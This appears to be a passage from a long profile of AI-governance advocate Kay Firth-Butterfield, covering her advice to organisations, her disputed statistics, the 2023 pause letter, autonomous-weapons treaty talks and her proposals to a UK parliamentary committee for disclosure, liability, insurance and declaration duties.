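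Her consultancy, Good Tech Advisory, sells this kind of education. Its clients include Fortune 500 companies, start-ups and charities, though she named none of them to the committee and gave no results. She told the IAPP that she advises companies and hospitals to start by asking vendors hard questions. Leaders should then base their AI principles on the organisation's existing mission statement and teach staff what the tools can and cannot do. She also asks leaders how they will choose their successors once every candidate performs well with AI's help.

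In hospitals, Firth-Butterfield worries most about records. If an AI system writes a false statement into a patient's notes and nobody corrects it, a later system may treat the error as fact. When her own doctor asked to record an appointment, she agreed on condition that the doctor check any notes the AI made. This safeguard is sensible, and it is practical as long as checking the notes takes less time than writing them.

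Executives often ask her why their employees don't use the AI they have bought. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, she answers that staff "don't trust you not to sack them, and they don't trust AI". She bases this on conversations with clients, not a survey, but it is plausible. She recommends training, and suggested that companies give every employee her book. Training may help people judge when to trust AI, but it cannot reassure someone whose employer is planning to cut jobs. The Forum's human resources toolkit addresses that fear better by recommending that companies involve employees before choosing the software and commit to using AI to support workers instead of replacing them.

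### *Coexisting with AI*

Firth-Butterfield's book *Coexisting with AI*, published by Wiley in January 2026, is for people without technical knowledge and follows the seven ages of man in Shakespeare's *As You Like It*. The chapter on the infant draws on her work on smart toys, and the one on the schoolboy is about education. The lover's chapter covers AI companions, which she thinks may isolate lonely people further. The soldier's is about autonomous weapons, and the justice's covers courts, surveillance and human rights. The chapter on the pantaloon, Shakespeare's foolish old man, is about business, and the book ends with healthcare and the prospect of robots looking after the elderly.

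In the business material, Firth-Butterfield argues that statements of principle are not enough, though she spent years helping to produce them, and that a company must decide in advance who is accountable for a decision when a system fails. *New book urges leaders to put AI accountability first* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the argument and quotes her at length, but it is a news item and does not assess the book. Most other coverage around publication consisted of interviews and announcements, so it offers little independent judgement.

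### Two figures she used in January 2026

Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator that each prompt uses about a quarter of a litre of water, plus energy. Google's measurement from August 2025 put the median text prompt to its Gemini apps at 0.26 millilitres, roughly a thousandth of her figure. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but left out the water that power stations use. At the US average of about three litres per kilowatt-hour, the 0.24 watt-hours used by each prompt would add around 0.7 millilitres, bringing the total to about one millilitre.

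A quarter of a litre was not a good figure for "each prompt" by 2026, although some estimates are higher. In 2024 the Washington Post, working with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water to write a 100-word email. Long tasks and video also use much more than a median text prompt. Her wider point, that companies should count the environmental impact of AI they buy from others, does not depend on the quarter-litre figure.

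Her other figure was about hallucinations, false statements that a generative AI system presents as fact. She told the committee that most foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, "have up to 60% hallucinations" and that the problem does not shrink as models improve. She named no source. The closest match is a test that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in March 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

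That is a serious failure at identifying news articles, but it is weak evidence of how often AI makes mistakes in a patient's notes. Her claim that hallucinations do not decrease was already wrong when she made it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. Its o4-mini model answered 75% of them wrongly and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini 26%, mainly because the newer model declined to answer about half. Error rates vary so much with the task and the model that a hospital would learn more by checking a sample of its own AI-written notes against recordings of the appointments.

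## AI risk, binding law and international rules

Kay Firth-Butterfield's measures for organisations protect people only from the organisations that adopt them, and even a careful hospital cannot retrain a model it rents. By January 2026 she was asking the UK Parliament for binding law that would apply to the companies that build AI as well as those that use it. She was not asking anyone to give up AI, and had told TIME two years earlier that she was "not an AI pessimist", after treatment for breast cancer.

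### The risks she stresses

Firth-Butterfield does not formally rank AI risks, but she most often discusses the harm AI already does to people with little power. She told TIME that women and people of colour suffer disproportionately. Biased software may keep someone from getting a job, unfairly reject a mortgage application or flag an innocent person as a security threat.

Research supports her on face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Those systems are old, and guessing gender is a different task from identifying a suspect, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the problem today. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about more recent harms, including deepfake sexualised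 images of women and girls, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

She also worries about who builds AI and who gets to use it. According to TU Wien's abstract for her June 2023 lecture, *Why does AI need to be Trustworthy* (2023), 80% of the world lacks the computing power to create large language models. She doubted the popular comparison of AI with the printing press, suggesting that cheap paper may have done more than the press to spread knowledge. Access matters for AI too, because a free chatbot is no use to someone without an internet connection. She told TIME that almost three billion people were offline, and in January 2026 she told The Innovator that the number was 2.6 billion. By then the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that estimates the number, had lowered it to 2.2 billion.

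Firth-Butterfield first raised the loss of autonomy when she gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 January 2026. She said AI reduces people to "simply data points", which damages their dignity and their ability to govern their own lives. Her example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had just used to make sexualised images of women and minors. She took the episode as proof that "humanity does not behave humanely without help from laws and regulations". The transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), has the wrong year in its header, but the UK Parliament page for the inquiry has the right one.

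Firth-Butterfield pays less attention to superintelligence, and her concern there is who decides whether to pursue it. She told the IAPP that companies such as OpenAI and Google were working towards it although the public had never said it wanted it. She thinks the public and elected governments should decide, because the question is too important to leave to commerce. She leaves open how likely a catastrophe is, and the slides for her 2023 lecture mention existential threat only as a question. Her position is difficult to put into practice because a national decision would bind only the companies that the government can reach, and voters in Britain have no say over a laboratory in California.

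### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had made a similar argument in March 2023, stating that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs could continue other research and keep selling existing products. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if those companies would not agree quickly.

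During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large concentrations of computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that governments or labs could define "more powerful than GPT-4" by setting a limit on the total computation used to train a model.

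Firth-Butterfield is reported to have signed the letter, but no public source seems to list her as a signatory or give her reasons. *AI leaders call for pause in systems training*, her news round-up for the Forum that month, described the letter and named several signatories but did not say that she was one of them. Her name on an early copy of the list would not prove that she signed, because the institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names before the official launch.

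Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, called a pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. Its technical advisers argued that some countries and organisations would ignore a halt and gain an advantage over those that obeyed. BCS (2023) preferred regulating the uses of AI to regulating the technology itself, with "sandboxes" where companies could test products safely. By 14 July, 1,374 people had signed BCS's own open letter.

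Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, told the World Economic Forum that critics had misread it as a ban on research. He said regulation needed time to catch up because the technology was moving fast and governments slowly. The institute argued that six months was too short for rivals to overtake the leading labs. That is fair for a pause of exactly six months, but the letter said "at least" six, and the institute conceded that its wider programme would take longer. The institute had a better precedent in biology, where scientists in the 1970s halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for resuming them, though they were not competing for a market as large as AI's.

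No pause followed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that work on advanced AI was still advancing rapidly six months later, though it credited the letter with making it more acceptable to express deep fears about AI. The letter had more than 30,000 signatures by its first anniversary, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. The demand for public support matches Firth-Butterfield's view, although she told the IAPP only who should decide and did not call for a ban.

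In response to the arrival of ChatGPT, the Forum held a summit on generative AI in San Francisco in late April 2023 and published thirty recommendations from it in June, under the name Presidio. That month it also launched the AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments and academics. Firth-Butterfield had left the Forum in April, before it published the recommendations or launched the alliance. She may have helped to plan the summit, but the alliance's later work belongs to her successors.

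### Why she wants international rules

Firth-Butterfield has made her case for international rules in parts, on separate occasions. Many of the companies she advises work in countries where AI rules are, as she told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, "changing, sporadic or, in fact, non-existent". Even in the United States, only about a third of states had any AI legislation when she spoke to the IAPP. A few companies in a few countries build the models that everyone else uses. A small country can pass a strict law, but it has little influence over how those companies design their products, and people without internet access have even less.

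National law is stronger than this suggests. The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and few large companies want to lose that market. National rules are weakest against dangers that do not depend on sales in the country, such as a foreign army's weapons or a foreign lab's attempt to build superintelligence.

In her June 2023 lecture *Why does AI need to be Trustworthy*, Firth-Butterfield asked whether AI needed "a nuclear type regulatory body", but the slides contain no design for one. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. She also disagreed with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had argued that companies should set the rules because governments do not understand the technology. In the lecture's abstract, she asked, "In what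 other industry would government accept such logic?"

The UN has no AI equivalent of a nuclear inspectorate. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence on non-military AI, and the dialogue gives governments a place to compare policies. Neither can inspect a data centre or penalise a company. The Council of Europe has gone further, with a legally binding convention on AI and human rights that opened for signature in 2024. But governments that join have wide discretion over how to deal with private companies. The UK had signed the convention but not ratified it by mid-November 2026.

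Verification would be the hardest part of copying the nuclear model. An inspector can weigh uranium, but anyone who has an AI model can copy it in minutes and hide it on ordinary hardware. Large data centres are easier to find, which is why the pause letter's signatories wanted governments to track computing power. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and ask the owner what they were training. Checking what a finished model can do would be much harder, and inspections would require the consent of the countries with the most advanced labs.

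### A new Geneva Convention

Firth-Butterfield is more definite about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Citing their use in Ukraine, she told The Innovator that the world would need a new Geneva Convention because the current one does not cover them. She is partly right, since none of the four conventions of 1949 mentions autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to any weapon. An army that uses an autonomous drone must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. A new treaty could clarify what those laws leave vague, including how much control a commander must keep and who is responsible for a machine's mistake.

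Governments failed to begin negotiating such a treaty when they met in Geneva in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to start negotiations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

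The new deadline is 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, which want more freedom to develop these weapons. Max Tegmark, who once sat on Firth-Butterfield's ethics panel at Lucid, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year. "Diplomats are very slow," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. Foulkes also reported in *Killer robots* (2026) that humanitarian groups had warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy.

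Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus process, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. Most of the world joined the resulting ban, but Russia, China and the United States did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make their use less respectable but leave out the armies most able to build them. It would also be hard to enforce, because a software update can let a piloted drone choose its own targets. In 2017, Firth-Butterfield said her greatest fear was domestic police use of autonomous weapons. A Geneva Convention would do little about that, because the laws of war govern armed conflict.

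### What she asked Parliament to do

Firth-Butterfield told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing human rights rules are "not fit for purpose" for AI. Most of her legal proposals address the problem that people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know AI played a part in it. She wanted regulation requiring organisations to disclose when they use AI and "in what specific way", whether on job application forms, doctors' documents or websites.

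Suppose an employer's software gives a woman a low score because she took a career break, and a recruiter rejects her after a glance at the score. Discrimination law may protect her, but she has no reason to suspect the software. UK data protection law gives people certain rights over significant decisions that machines make alone, but the recruiter's glance may be enough to exclude her case. If the application form carried a notice about the software, she could ask how the employer used the score and complain if the answer was poor. Firth-Butterfield wanted legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman to back up such complaints, though she admitted this was "probably clutching at straws". Regulators should be able to investigate and impose fines where human rights are at stake.

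Iulian Serban of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, supported notices but warned that people might click through them without reading, as they do with cookie banners. He said he did not know how to prevent this. Firth-Butterfield proposed AI literacy as the remedy, which is sensible but slow to build.

She argued that the developers of foundation models owe a duty of care and should be liable for the damage they cause. Courts were already hearing negligence claims, and Google and the chatbot company Character.AI had just settled one over a child's death. She opposed giving AI legal personhood because a machine cannot appear in court and probably has no money to pay damages. She also suggested that models used by the public carry labels like those on food, and cited the Forum's Smart Toy Awards as a precedent.

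Compulsory insurance was her most original suggestion. An insurer would charge a hospital more for a diagnostic system with a record of errors than for a tool that books appointments, and might refuse to cover an untested system. She thought this might be the fastest way to slow AI down while governments considered human rights. The proposal depends on her liability proposal, because insurers price only losses for which their customers could be held liable. They would also struggle to price rare disasters with no claims history.

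As a barrister, she also wondered whether the law needs to deal specifically with harm to the courts, where lawyers now encounter invented case law and deepfaked evidence. She referred to a case that appears in the transcript as "Elandi", almost certainly *Ayinde v Haringey*. In that June 2025 ruling, the High Court warned lawyers that they could face professional discipline or contempt proceedings for citing fictitious cases.

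The hearing left two questions open. Lord Murray asked what the penalties for breaches should be, and the chair told all three witnesses to consider the question and reply in writing. Baroness Kennedy asked how criminal law could deal with a bot that grooms people for crime, since a machine has no guilty mind. Firth-Butterfield had begun to answer when the chair, short of time, moved on.

### The Modern Slavery Act as a model

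Firth-Butterfield, who had written two textbooks on human trafficking, also proposed that companies make declarations about responsible AI under a law resembling the Modern Slavery Act 2015. She called this "a good carrot and stick". She had in mind section 54 of the Act, which requires companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage.

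The incentive to comply is a good reputation with customers and investors, but enforcement is weak. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps against forced labour. If it publishes nothing, the government can ask a court to order a statement, but the section contains no fines. An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of eligible companies were not complying, and in 2021 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found that the government had never sought a court order. In 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the UK had fallen behind countries that require companies to look for abuses and act on them. The Act has made many boards discuss forced labour, but there is little evidence that the statements have reduced it.

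An AI version would probably have the same fault. A bank could declare that it has an ethics policy and an advisory board without revealing how often its loan software makes mistakes. The law would work better if companies had to include test results, complaints and corrections in each declaration, and if the regulator Firth-Butterfield wants could fine them for false or missing declarations.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights chose a stronger approach. In September 2026 it made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on AI developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The committee found the present law "patchy and confused" and objected that developers can pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that deploy their systems. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill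 needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator and said that no country's current approach was "fit for purpose".

Much of this resembles Firth-Butterfield's evidence, but that does not prove her influence, because Serban and the third witness, James Drayson of Locai Labs, also wanted duties on developers and independent oversight. A new regulator would need money as well as powers. The UK already has at least 13 regulators whose work involves AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and they told the committee that statutory powers alone would not be enough. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 17 November.

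### What changed after 2018

In 2018 Firth-Butterfield wanted formal regulation mainly for vulnerable groups, but by 2026 she wanted a statute and a regulator for everyone. She had once argued for standards mainly because AI was developing so quickly, but now she recommended insurance partly because it might slow AI down. Her views had begun to change by June 2023, when she rejected Schmidt's case for leaving the rules to companies.

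She still wants clear accountability for harm, careful procurement and an explanation for the people affected. She still believes that good rules shape innovation without hindering it, and she offered the committee voluntary measures alongside the legal ones. Her Modern Slavery Act proposal is the closest to her work at the Forum because, although the declaration would be compulsory, companies would improve their conduct mainly to protect their reputations unless Parliament added penalties.
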